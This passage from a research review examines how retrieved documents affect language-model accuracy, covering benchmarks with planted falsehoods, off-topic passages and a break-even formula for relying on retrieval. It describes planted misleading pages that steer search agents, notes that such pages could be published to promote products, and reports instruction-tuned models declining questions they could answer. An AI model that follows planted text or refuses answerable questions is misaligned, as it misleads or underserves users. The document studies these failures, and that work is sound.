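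Balakavi then had the models extract only the products, quantities, budget and deadline from the transcript, and used ordinary code to compare these facts with the price list and the policy. This caught 81% to 90% of the bad deals, depending on the model.

The two methods behind these numbers did not have the same information. The models that accepted the claims saw only the transcript, while the code also had the company's records. Balakavi argues that the models failed because the representative persuaded them, not because they lacked the price list. The evidence is that 31 of the 35 budget and deadline failures came with a false claim. But a model without prices might have approved those deals anyway, and only four failures without a false claim remain for comparison. Balakavi acknowledges that the design cannot establish that the claims caused the errors.

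Another of Balakavi's experiments suggests that missing information explains much of the problem, at least for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 30 of the 31 false claims when it had only the transcript. When it also had the catalogue in its prompt and answered a separate question about each requirement, it got 16 of 19 budget cases and 7 of 10 deadline cases right, nearly as many as the code did. Over all the calls, it scored 76% with its own calculations and 80% when code did them. The difference was larger for GPT-5, which scored 64% and 81%.

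Supplying the records could also lower accuracy. GPT-4o-mini fell from 41% to 18% when it received the records as text and had to reason to a single verdict. It detected more of the real problems but also reported many that did not exist.

Only 31 cases involved a contradiction, so the exact rates are uncertain. For a model that accepted 27 of the 31, the 95% interval runs from 71% to 95%. Balakavi also works for a company that sells software based on the recommended procedure. Still, the study shows that recent models seldom withhold approval because a seller's claim is unverified. RAG-Stress has better evidence on how often models give up something they already knew, which this study does not show.

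A model may not know about a particular medical trial but still have good reason to doubt it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment improved some outcome in a set of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment's name, in both the question and the trial reports, with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items. In some, the reports appear to show that patients benefited from heroin or a bowling ball.

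Without the trial reports, the nine models tested often answered that the effect of a fake treatment was uncertain. With the reports, they mostly drew the same conclusions as for the real treatment. When the fake treatment was a toxic substance, up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was strange.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling the models to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. Mo and colleagues also told them to question whether the evidence was plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if it was not. Even then, each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher for the substituted treatments than for the real ones. The researchers also tested two additions on two small models: a warning from another model that the evidence looked implausible, and a reminder of the answer the tested model had given without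 the reports. Both slightly increased caution, but the models still tended to follow the reports. Mo and colleagues conclude that a solution probably requires changes in training.

They also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read trial reports about a toaster. They trained a simple classifier to use this activity to tell household objects from medical treatments. At the first mention, the activity for "toaster" still resembled that for an object, but after about six mentions the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. Random sentences from other trials, with the word "toaster" inserted, did not have this effect. The model seems to have started from its ordinary knowledge of toasters and moved away from it as the reports continued. This result covers one word in one model, so it is at most a hint about the mechanism.

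MedCounterFact measures how closely models adhere to the reports, not how often a right answer becomes wrong. The questions are about what the given studies found, so "the heroin group did better" could be an accurate answer, even though it would be dangerous as advice. Mo and colleagues say they do not want to prescribe how models should respond to every false context.

### Is following false text an error?

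Some researchers would count many of the failures above as successes. The benchmark *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) pairs about 1,000 school science questions with text that contradicts well-known facts, for example by stating that wood is magnetic. The prompt includes the instruction to answer "using only the information provided in the context". A model scores a point for answering that wood is magnetic, but not for answering from its own knowledge. RAG-Stress would record the first answer as a harmful override.

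There are good reasons for FaithEval's rule. A user may want to know what a contract or a novel contains, whether or not it is true. The model's memory may also be out of date, since prices change and athletes break records. A model that always answered from memory when the retrieved text disagreed with it would miss the updates that RAG is meant to supply. Ming and colleagues therefore treat factual hallucination and unfaithfulness to the text as separate failures, and their benchmark measures only the second.

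By this reasoning, the misleading rates under RAG-Stress's strict instruction mostly show that the models followed the instruction, which was to answer from the documents even if these seemed mistaken. Zhou and colleagues accept that the direction of the effect was predictable, and present its size as the finding.

The objection is weaker against the results under the soft instruction, which allowed models to disagree with the documents. The commercial models still adopted the foil on about 10% of the TriviaQA questions they had answered correctly. That figure may overstate the error rate, because the instruction told models to prefer their own knowledge only over documents that conflict with "well-known facts". A model that deferred to a document about obscure trivia was arguably following the instruction.

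Following the developer's instructions also does not protect the reader from wrong documents. In many products, a developer writes the instructions and somebody else reads the answer. The developer may tell the model to adhere strictly to the documents, believing they are reliable. A reader who asks when the Tarnhollow Bridge opened will then receive "1913" without knowing that the model would otherwise have answered "1931". Whether this counts as a model error depends on whether the developer's request or the reader's is the standard, but the reader has a false belief in both cases.

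A model could often satisfy both people by giving the document's answer and adding that it conflicts with what the model learned in training. These benchmarks provide little evidence of how often models would do so. RAG-Stress required a short phrase with no explanation, which ruled out such a warning. FaithEval has a separate task that rewards models for pointing out a conflict, but only between two parts of the supplied text. The models in Mo and colleagues' study could have given a warning, because they explained their reasoning before they answered, but they rarely did so once they had read the trial reports.

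## What happens when the evidence is irrelevant but not false?

A search can also return documents that are true but do not answer the question. Suppose a user asks when the Tarnhollow Bridge opened, and the search finds only a railway history that does not mention the bridge but correctly states that the nearby Tarnhollow Viaduct opened in 1928. A model that learned the bridge's date in training could ignore the history and answer "1931". It could also decline to answer because the history does not contain the date, or it could wrongly give the viaduct's date, "1928".

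Only the answer "1928" gives the reader a false belief, but a model that declines may withhold a correct answer it knew. How the model responds depends on the instructions, its training and how closely the retrieved text resembles an answer.

### Declining to answer a question the model knows

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions about well-known people and places. The model's instructions were to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the passages were insufficient.

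| What the model received | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| No passages, different prompt | 83.7% | 0% |
| Passages from an ordinary search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true passages on other topics | 0% | 100% |

With the off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. Those runs covered only 37 different questions, so if we count each question once, zero correct answers is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

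A model without passages cannot follow an instruction to use only the passages, so for the closed-book test Fasolino told it to answer from its own knowledge. The drop from 83.7% to zero therefore combines the effect of the passages with the effect of the instruction. A fairer comparison would give the model the off-topic passages and let it use its own knowledge. The experiment still shows that the model could answer most of these questions and that a strict prompt with off-topic passages stopped it from answering any.

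Fasolino concludes that the passages replace the model's knowledge rather than compete with it. The results fit this conclusion, but they would be the same if the model recalled each answer and withheld it as instructed.

Ordinary search caused the same problem on a smaller scale. When the search failed to find the answer, the model no longer answered correctly on eight questions it had gotten right from memory. Asked which team the American footballer Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

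Such refusals may warn a developer that something is wrong with the documents, but they do not show whether the text is irrelevant or false. In another part of the study, Fasolino inserted false statements into the passages, and the model declined in 63% of the runs where all three passages were false. More than half of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood also declined to commit to it, so an answer can contain a false statement even when the model refuses.

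### How training to follow instructions changes the response

A base language model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use, is a base model trained further to follow requests. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the two kinds on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They called a question easy for a model if it could answer correctly without documents, and hard otherwise.

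Each prompt contained one document. A relevant document contained or supported the right answer, a distracting one resembled the question without supporting the answer, and a random one came from the search results for a different question. Some documents in the distracting group contradicted the right answer, so not all of them were merely irrelevant. The table shows the results for Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA.

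| Document | Version of the model | Easy questions: correct / wrong / declined | Hard questions: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Base | 92% / 4% / 3% | 53% / 36% / 12% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 90% / 7% / 3% | 65% / 28% / 7% |
| Distracting | Base | 80% / 16% / 5% | 15% / 72% / 13% |
| | Instruction-tuned | 9% / 30% / 62% | 1% / 25% / 74% |
| Random | Base | 89% / 7% / 4% | 16% / 65% / 19% |
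| | Instruction-tuned | 2% / 1% / 98% | 0% / 2% / 98% |

Given a random document, the base model mostly answered from memory, while the tuned model almost always declined to answer. Declining lost correct answers on the easy questions, where the base model was right 89% of the time, but avoided errors on the hard questions, where the base model gave wrong answers to 65%.

Whether the tuned model's caution helps therefore depends on how many questions it can answer from memory. Of the TriviaQA questions, 150 were easy for Gemma and 50 were hard. Weighting the two groups by size gives a rough overall comparison, if the same split applies to both versions of the model. With random documents, the tuned model gave about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the base model, but also 70 points fewer right ones. With distracting documents, the two versions gave wrong answers about equally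 often (30% for the base model and 29% for the tuned one), but the base model answered 63% of the questions correctly and the tuned model 7%.

The trade-off was better on PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects and where two-thirds of the questions were hard for Gemma. By the same calculation, the tuned model gave wrong answers 15 points less often with distracting documents and right answers 17 points less often. A model's memory contains almost nothing about private files, so declining to answer would be the right response to nearly every irrelevant document.

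Other tuned models declined less consistently. When given random documents, Llama 4 still answered 39% of its easy TriviaQA questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 34%. But on PopQA, both scored below 1% on questions they had answered correctly without a document.

Yeh and Li print the prompts for judging answers and sorting documents, but not the prompt for answering the questions. If that prompt included an instruction to rely on the document, some of the difference between base and tuned models may arise because tuned models follow instructions better. The tuned models' refusals would then have much the same cause as the refusals in Fasolino's study.

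Yeh and Li also measured the models' internal activity at the end of the prompt, just before the first word of the response. In tuned models, adding a random document changed this activity greatly, and larger changes went with more refusals. In base models, the activity changed little. They infer that the tuned models detect uninformative text and then switch to refusing. But activity measured so close to the response would probably differ between an answer and a refusal whatever the reason for refusing.

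Their comparison of earlier and later layers, the successive stages in which a model processes text, is more informative. In Llama 4, the activity for random documents had separated from the rest by layer 23, while the activity for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated completely. This suggests that the model can easily detect a document on the wrong subject but has more trouble with one on the right subject that lacks the answer. Similarly, on easy questions, the tuned version of Gemma gave a wrong answer 30% of the time with a distracting document and less than 1% of the time with a random one.

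### Falling back on memory

A developer can also let the model use its memory when the documents don't contain an answer. Pu (2026), in *BELIEFRAG*, did this with a system that, after each search, can discard passages, search again or answer. In the answer prompt, Pu instructed gpt-oss-120b to use the documents but to give its single best answer if they did not contain one.

In one example, the question was which English group included a drummer who had signed with the record label Private Music. The system found a passage naming Ringo Starr as the drummer, but its next search returned three passages that mentioned neither Starr nor the Beatles. The model answered "The Beatles" anyway, presumably from memory. The answer was correct, but a strict groundedness test would mark it as unsupported.

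When Pu replaced 80% of the retrieved passages with irrelevant text, BELIEFRAG still answered 87% of the questions correctly, three percentage points below its score on clean evidence. Three simpler systems scored 80% to 82%. False passages lowered accuracy much more. When the passages supported a wrong answer, BELIEFRAG gave that answer to 25% of the questions and the right one to only 30%. The simpler systems gave the wrong answer that the passages supported to 35% to 41% of the questions.

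Pu concludes that models can ignore irrelevant text more easily than they can resist a plausible falsehood. That is probably true for text like this, and it fits the high misleading rates in RAG-Stress. But the noise test left a fifth of the passages in place, and those may have contained the answer. The test therefore shows that a model can find good evidence among irrelevant passages. We can infer less from it about whether the model would answer from memory if every passage were irrelevant.

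Pu's main comparison suggests that retrieval can keep a model from giving answers it knows, even when it is allowed to answer from memory. On 100 TriviaQA questions, gpt-oss-120b's F1 score, which measures how well the words of an answer match the reference, was 0.77 without retrieval and 0.68 after a single search that returned five passages. The prompt asked for an answer even when the passages lacked one, so the loss probably came mostly from wrong answers rather than refusals. The score also fell on PopQA, from 0.38 to 0.32, but rose on the other four datasets. With 100 questions per dataset, chance could explain part of either loss, and some of the passages may have been false.

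### Taking an answer from text about something else

To find out which passages cause such mistakes, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, gave models one passage at a time. The prompt told the model to answer from the passage, or to write NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer. They excluded passages that contained or implied the right answer, and scored the rest:

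DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage and P is the probability that the model declines. A score near 0 means that the model will almost certainly decline when the passage lacks an answer, and a score near 1 means that it will almost certainly answer anyway.

The score also counts correct answers from memory, so it measures the model's failure to decline to answer and does not show that the model took a wrong answer from the passage. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use it mainly to compare passages for the same question, since knowing the answer should affect the passages' scores similarly.

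They also checked whether high-scoring passages caused errors even when the prompt included the right passage. Across seven open models, average accuracy on Natural Questions was 81% with the right passage alone. It fell to 79% when they added a passage with a score below 0.2, and to 72% with one above 0.8. Adding the high-scoring passages lowered accuracy by 6 points for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, and by about 11 points for the smallest models.

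Better search does not remove distracting passages. The irrelevant passages ranked highest were also the most distracting on average, and adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. The likely reason is that search systems give higher ranks to passages that look as if they answer the question, and that resemblance can also mislead the model that reads them.

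A developer who improves the search should therefore expect its remaining mistakes to be harder for the model to recognise. This does not mean that better search makes answers worse overall, because the comparison covers only irrelevant passages, and a better search also finds the right passage more often. Switching models may not help much, because passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others. The rank correlations between models' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that two models ranked the passages identically.

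A passage can mislead a model even when it mentions a wrong answer only to reject it. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again" and given two passages. The right passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The other, written by a language model for the test, said it was a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

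Search agents make similar mistakes when they rely on true statements that answer a slightly different question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, give the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture. It finds an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake, and gives that film as its answer.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and changed each one slightly so that it had a different answer. They asked the agents the original questions, but planted pages among the search results that correctly answered the altered ones. Each agent answered every question three times with the planted pages and three times without them. The table averages the results over the four benchmarks.

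| Agent's model | Accuracy, without → with planted pages | Gave the nearby answer | Gave it where the agent had been right without the pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 48% → 39% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% → 38% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% → 56% | 9% | 8% |

Across the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench. The agents gave the nearby answer much more often than the drop in accuracy suggests, partly because it often replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway. The main results do not include how often the agents gave the nearby answer without the planted pages, so some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes.

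Gemini's low rates may reflect how rarely it opened the planted pages rather than how carefully it read them. In 100 runs per model on xbench, extracts from these pages always appeared in the search results, but Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43% to 52% with the planted pages. In at least one case, it used the nearby answer as a clue to the right one, so text that doesn't answer a question can still help a model find the answer.

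An irrelevant fact can also mislead an agent that recognises it as irrelevant. One question was about a compound's identification number in PubChem, a chemical database, and the planted page gave a molecular weight of 325.8. Tongyi DeepResearch recognised that this was a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's identification number. The rate of nearby answers does not include errors like this.

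Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in mind and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On xbench, this reduced the rate of nearby answers from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the planted pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the agent seems to have replaced many nearby answers with other wrong ones.

The planted pages matched the questions unusually well, and the researchers made sure the search could return them, so these figures, like the rates in RAG-Stress, do not measure how often an ordinary search returns such a page. The researchers point out that someone could publish such pages deliberately, for example to promote a product that almost meets a buyer's requirements. A filter for false statements would not catch these pages, because everything on them would be true.

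### When the groundedness check passes too

Mistakes of this kind can be hard to detect. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studied medical systems that were asked about one drug and presented evidence for another as if it applied. The citations are real and the findings appear in the cited documents, so the answer can pass automated checks for faithfulness, hallucination and citations.

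An answer that uses a trial of drug Y to support a claim about drug X should fail under a strict definition of groundedness, because the trial does not support the claim. A judge will miss this if it checks that the reported result appears in the documents but not which drug the result belongs to. The problem is therefore more with how the checks work than with the idea of groundedness.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the conditions. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, the models made it in 8% to 87% of cases. Training on medical text did not prevent the error, which medical and biomedical models made in up to 86.7% of cases. In a deployed system, the error occurred for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease combinations, and for 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs. The deployed rates are better evidence about ordinary use,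 though they come from one system.

When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the misleading drug-specific clinical findings from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing one drug's results to another, but they invented unsupported claims instead of declining to answer. Checking that the cited evidence concerns the drug in the question worked better. The check found 98.7% of the misattributed answers, and 97% of the answers it flagged were in fact misattributed.

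### Can random documents help?

Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), some of whom later measured the distracting effect, reported in *Rethinking Relevance* that irrelevant text could improve answers, as long as it was random. They tested Llama 2 7B-Chat, now an old model, on Natural Questions.

The first tests added related documents that did not contain the answer. The model was right 56.4% of the time when given only the document with the answer. Adding one of these distracting documents reduced this to 42.8%, and adding eighteen reduced it to 37.8%, so the first one caused nearly three-quarters of the loss.

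Random Wikipedia documents, by contrast, sometimes improved accuracy. When the model received the top four search results, whether or not they contained the answer, it was right 18.7% of the time. Adding 15 random documents raised this to 25.3%. The researchers describe this 6.6-percentage-point gain as 35%, which is the relative increase. They suggest that the random text helps the model focus on the useful documents, but these experiments do not test that explanation. With only one search result, however, adding one random document lowered accuracy from 16.2% to 13.1%.

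Yeh and Li's results give only limited support to the idea that random documents help. They added either three random or three distracting documents to one relevant document, and tested three tuned models on the easy and hard questions from four datasets. That makes 24 comparisons with the relevant document alone.

| Documents added to the relevant one | Comparisons where accuracy rose | Comparisons where accuracy fell | Average change |
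|---|---|---|---|
| Three random | 8 | 16 | −2 points |
| Three distracting | 0 | 24 | −10 points |

The biggest gain from random documents was 13 points, for Qwen3-Next-80B on the hard PopQA questions, but there were only 48 of those. Gemma did worse with random documents in all eight of its comparisons.

Yeh and Li conclude that one relevant document keeps a model's answers stable even when the other documents are irrelevant. This is reasonable for random documents, but it understates the harm from distracting ones. Those lowered scores by an average of 14 points on the hard questions, where the model most needs its documents.

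Their test used newer models and far fewer random documents than the 2024 study, so it does not rule out a benefit from adding fifteen random documents. But the evidence for that benefit comes mainly from one old model that got most questions wrong with or without the extra text. Amiraz and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 study, now cite it for the weaker claim that random passages do not make answers worse.

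## How good must retrieval be before closer adherence pays?

Relying closely on retrieved documents makes a model more accurate when they correct its mistakes, but less accurate when they lead it to replace right answers with wrong ones. Whether accuracy improves overall depends on how often the search returns good and bad documents, and on how much the model already knows. If the model would have been right anyway, the documents can only leave its answer unchanged or make it wrong.

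### A break-even formula

A simple formula makes the trade-off precise. It is a simplification made for this purpose, and none of the studies proposes it. Suppose the evidence supports the right answer for a share q of the questions, a wrong answer for a share w, and no answer for a share u, so that q + w + u = 1. The model's closed-book accuracy is m. When the evidence supports an answer, the model adopts it with probability g and otherwise answers from memory. When the evidence supports no answer, the model always answers from memory. Its accuracy is then

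q[g + (1 − g)m] + w(1 − g)m + um = m + g[q(1 − m) − wm].

The term q(1 − m) is the share of questions where good evidence could correct a wrong answer, and wm is the share where misleading evidence could replace a right one. Raising g improves accuracy only if

q(1 − m) > wm, which is the same as q/w > m/(1 − m).

The share u has dropped out, because irrelevant evidence does no harm to a model that ignores it. But many models decline to answer when their documents lack the answer, especially under strict instructions. If following the evidence also means declining in those cases, accuracy becomes

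m + g(q − m),

and closer adherence helps only if q > m. A model that always follows its evidence is right exactly when the evidence is, so it scores q, while a model that never does scores m.

| Closed-book accuracy | Break-even if the model uses memory when evidence is irrelevant | Break-even if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 good results for every 7 misleading ones | Good evidence for 30% of questions |
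| 80% | 4 good results for every misleading one | Good evidence for 80% of questions |

A model that knows more therefore needs cleaner retrieval. Suppose a search returns good evidence for 60% of questions, misleading evidence for 10% and irrelevant evidence for 30%. Compare a weaker model that answers 30% of questions correctly from memory with a stronger one that answers 80%. If they use memory when the evidence is irrelevant, going from never following the evidence to always following it raises the weaker model's accuracy by 39 percentage points, but the stronger one's by only 4. If they decline to answer when the evidence is irrelevant, the same change raises the weaker model's accuracy by 30 points and lowers the stronger one's by 20. A developer who switches to a more knowledgeable model but keeps the old search and strict prompt could get fewer correct answers than the new model gives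 without retrieval.

Earlier results fit both versions. When Fasolino's model had to answer only from passages found by an ordinary search, it did worse than it did from memory, as we would expect if q was below m. In the radiology study, 46% of questions had relevant material, and the models could already answer more than that from memory. Accuracy still rose with retrieval, probably because the models fell back on memory when the material did not help.

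The formula treats a refusal and a wrong answer as equally bad. When a wrong answer does more damage, these figures understate the value of refusing.

### Where the formula is too simple

The formula uses the same m for every kind of evidence, which assumes that the search is no more likely to succeed on questions the model can already answer than on others. But a famous subject has many pages for a search to find and also appears often in training data. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 200 questions. From memory, the model answered 37.1% of the questions for which the search had found the answer and 10.0% of the others.

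To allow for this, we can write m₁ for closed-book accuracy on questions with good evidence and m₂ for closed-book accuracy on questions with misleading evidence. The break-even ratio q/w is then m₂/(1 − m₁). Following good evidence corrects fewer mistakes, but following misleading evidence also replaces fewer right answers, so the break-even can move either way. If a model knows 80% of answers overall, but 90% where the evidence is good and 60% where it misleads, it needs six good results for every misleading one, up from four. The condition q > m does not change, because it compares two overall scores, regardless of which questions make them up.

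The formula also assumes that a model follows right and wrong evidence equally often. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, a different benchmark from Zhou and colleagues' RAG-Stress, provide a counterexample. They turned exam questions into short reference articles that state the right answer, then had a language model corrupt the articles. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% without articles, 98.6% with clean ones and 27% with ones containing false answers. If a share s of questions came with clean articles and the rest with false ones, retrieval would break even with memory when

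98.6s + 27(1 − s) = 42.3, so s ≈ 21%.

With no irrelevant evidence, the simple formula would put the break-even at 42%. The actual figure is lower because the model used almost every clean article but still gave some right answers when the articles were false. If g₁ and g₂ are the chances of following right and misleading evidence, the condition for retrieval to beat memory becomes

q/w > (g₂/g₁) · m/(1 − m).

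A more discerning model has a lower g₂/g₁, so it can work with a worse search. The 21% is probably too low for ordinary use, because an article written from an exam question is close to an answer key. Real documents are harder to use, so good ones would help less.

Stricter instructions may also raise g₂ without raising g₁. In the RAG-Stress audit, the strict instruction raised harmful override by 10 to 14 points and beneficial correction by at most about 2. Even with that 2-point gain, the instruction would help only if q/w were at least about five to seven times m/(1 − m). For a model that knows half the answers, retrieval would have to return at least five good results for every misleading one.

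### Training the same model with and without a faithfulness reward

*MedAgent-R1* comes closer to a direct test. It used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a medical search agent, both based on Qwen2.5-7B. The outcome-only version was rewarded for correct answers. The faithfulness-trained version was rewarded for a correct answer only if the passages it cited supported every claim in its explanation, with an additional reward for stronger support.

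The researchers then replaced the retrieved passages, in one test with passages for other questions and in another with a note that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Version | Normal search | Irrelevant passages | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Outcome-only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Faithfulness-trained | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

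Irrelevant passages cost the faithfulness-trained version 16.62 points and the outcome-only version 5.18. If the search works normally for a share s of questions and returns irrelevant passages for the rest, the two versions tie when

75.12s + 58.50(1 − s) = 74.56s + 69.38(1 − s), so s = 10.88/11.44 ≈ 95%.

Below 95%, the outcome-only version is more accurate. With "nothing found" in place of irrelevant passages, the tie comes at 96%.

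These figures depend on a lead of only 0.56 points under normal search, which is about as large as the variation between training runs. If the true lead were 1 point, the tie point would fall to 92%, and if there were no lead, the faithfulness-trained version would never be ahead. A 14-billion-parameter pair showed a similar lead of 0.54 points, which is some evidence that the lead is real but small. The normal scores match the averages over four full benchmarks, while the other scores come from a sample of 800 questions. Sampling error alone could therefore shift each drop by about 3 points, which is not enough to close the 11-point gap under irrelevant passages.

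The tie is measured in disruptions to the search rather than in q. "Normal search" already includes whatever bad passages the search usually returns, so the share of questions with good evidence at the tie is probably below 95%. The test also used no false passages, and such passages might have hurt the faithfulness-trained version more.

Faithfulness training explains only part of the gap. When the search found nothing, the outcome-only version scored about 10 points higher than the model had before reinforcement learning, and the faithfulness-trained version scored about 3 points lower. So roughly three-quarters of the 13-point gap arose because outcome-only training made the model better at answering without evidence. The break-even formula doesn't account for this because it holds m fixed while g changes, and here the training changed both.

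The faithfulness reward reduced the share of claims without a supporting citation from 31.8% to 4.7%, and the safety score on simulated patient consultations rose from 51.3 to 64.5 out of 100. Accuracy was not the reward's main purpose, and these gains could justify some loss of accuracy when the search fails.

### When each prompt mixes good and bad documents

So far, each question has come with a single kind of evidence. *Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models ten documents per question and varied how many were noisy. About a third of the noisy documents supported a wrong answer, and the rest were low-quality, related but unhelpful, or off topic. GPT-4 graded the answers and could give partial credit. The table shows average scores on 1,584 questions that need only one fact.

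| Model | Memory only | Ten good documents | One good, nine noisy | Ten noisy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 | 7.4 | 14% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.5 | 84.1 | 45.2 | 22.7 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 44.9 | 18.0 | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 52.2 | 14.2 | 39% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 54.1 | 84.2 | 57.6 | 28.0 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 58.8 | 28.9 | 49% |

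The last column, calculated from the others, assumes that each question comes with either ten good documents or ten noisy ones. It gives the share of questions that must have good documents for retrieval to do as well as memory. As the formula predicts, models with higher memory scores needed a larger share, with one exception among the six. These break-even shares are also fairly close to the memory scores, as the condition q > m implies.

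The two Llama-3.1 models show why. With ten good documents, the 8B model gained 50 points from corrected mistakes, while the 70B model, which had fewer mistakes to correct, gained only 31. With ten noisy documents, the 8B model lost 24 points through wrong answers and refusals on questions it had known how to answer, and the 70B model lost 31.

The prompt allowed models to decline to answer, so the memory scores may understate what the models know. Qwen-2.5-7B declined 66% of the questions when it had no documents, so its true break-even may be higher.

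The benchmark also included SKR, a method that asks the model whether it needs documents and, if it says no, lets it answer from memory. This tests looser reliance more directly than removing the documents does. With ten good documents, SKR lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84.1 to 41.5, and with ten noisy ones it raised the score from 18.0 to 36.7. Always supplying the documents would therefore score higher than SKR if at least 31% of questions came with good documents and the rest with noisy ones. By the same calculation, the threshold for Llama-3.1-70B is 52%.

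Retrieval could be much noisier and still help when sets mixed good and noisy documents. All six models did better with one good document among nine noisy ones than from memory. Zhang and colleagues report that scores collapse once more than half of the documents are noisy, but these models' scores fell most per document when the last good one was removed. This suggests that developers should care more about finding at least one good document for every question than about removing every bad one.

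The kind of noise matters too. The table below shows four mixes that the researchers designed to resemble real search results.

| Good documents | Documents supporting a wrong answer | Other noise | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 75.2 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 46.8 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 69.9 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 47.5 | 33.6 |

When each set had three good documents, adding two more misleading ones lowered both models' scores by more than 25 points. The formula's focus on misleading evidence is therefore right, but the ratio of good to misleading documents in a prompt does not determine the score, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.8 with three of each and 69.9 with two of each. The formula's q and w count questions, and there is no simple way to assign a question to either when its documents disagree.

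Questions that combine several facts did not fit this pattern, because even ten noisy documents were better than none. Llama-3.1-70B scored 47.7 from memory and 65.9 with only noisy documents. Fewer refusals account for some of this 18.2-point gain, but the refusal rate fell by only 9 points. The noisy documents probably contained useful clues, such as the names of the people or places involved, so a count of "good" documents can understate how useful the retrieved documents are.

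### Ordinary search results

Researchers chose these noise levels, and the noise in a real search may be well above or below the break-even point. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 1,500 questions, using whatever passages two standard search methods returned from Wikipedia. They supplied between 5 and 100 passages in different orders. The answer with passages was at least as good as the answer without them in more than 80% of cases for every model, and in more than 90% for GPT-4o and o3-mini. The paper calls this share the no-degradation rate.

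This is more encouraging than the tests with planted errors, perhaps because Wikipedia contains relatively few false statements. That probably makes w small, and under the formula a model that falls back on memory then needs only a modest q.

But the no-degradation rate can make harmful overrides look rarer than they are. If a model answers a question wrongly from memory, the passages cannot make it worse, so the question counts in the model's favour. For answers that are simply right or wrong,

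no-degradation rate = 1 − m × (share of right answers lost).

A model that knew nothing would have a no-degradation rate of 100%, because it would have no correct answers to lose. Mistral-Large did worse with passages than without on about 14% of the questions. If it knew 60% of the answers, for example, it lost nearly a quarter of the ones it knew. Passages also lowered its overall accuracy. Cao and colleagues found that larger models often had lower no-degradation rates because they knew more answers to begin with. The researchers advise caution when adding retrieval to models that already know a lot. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which tested repeated searches on scientific questions, also found the smallest net gain for a Mistral Large model, because it lost more answers it had known.

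*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, found that retrieval often lowered the accuracy of small models too. Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it, depending on the collection searched. Averaged over seven datasets, the largest gain for any model was 1.18 points. A small model can already answer most of the questions on a particular exam correctly, so the break-even point depends on the model's accuracy on the questions it receives rather than its size.

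Small models may also fail to use good evidence. Pandey calculated the net effect of retrieval in much the same way as the formula, but with measured gains and losses. Qwen2.5-7B knew 18.5% of the answers. With ordinary search results, it answered 8.0% of the questions it had not known and lost 51.2% of the answers it had:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points.

Even when every question came with a passage containing the answer, the net effect was only +4.2 points. The formula would predict a large gain here, because it assumes a model that follows its evidence also reads it correctly.

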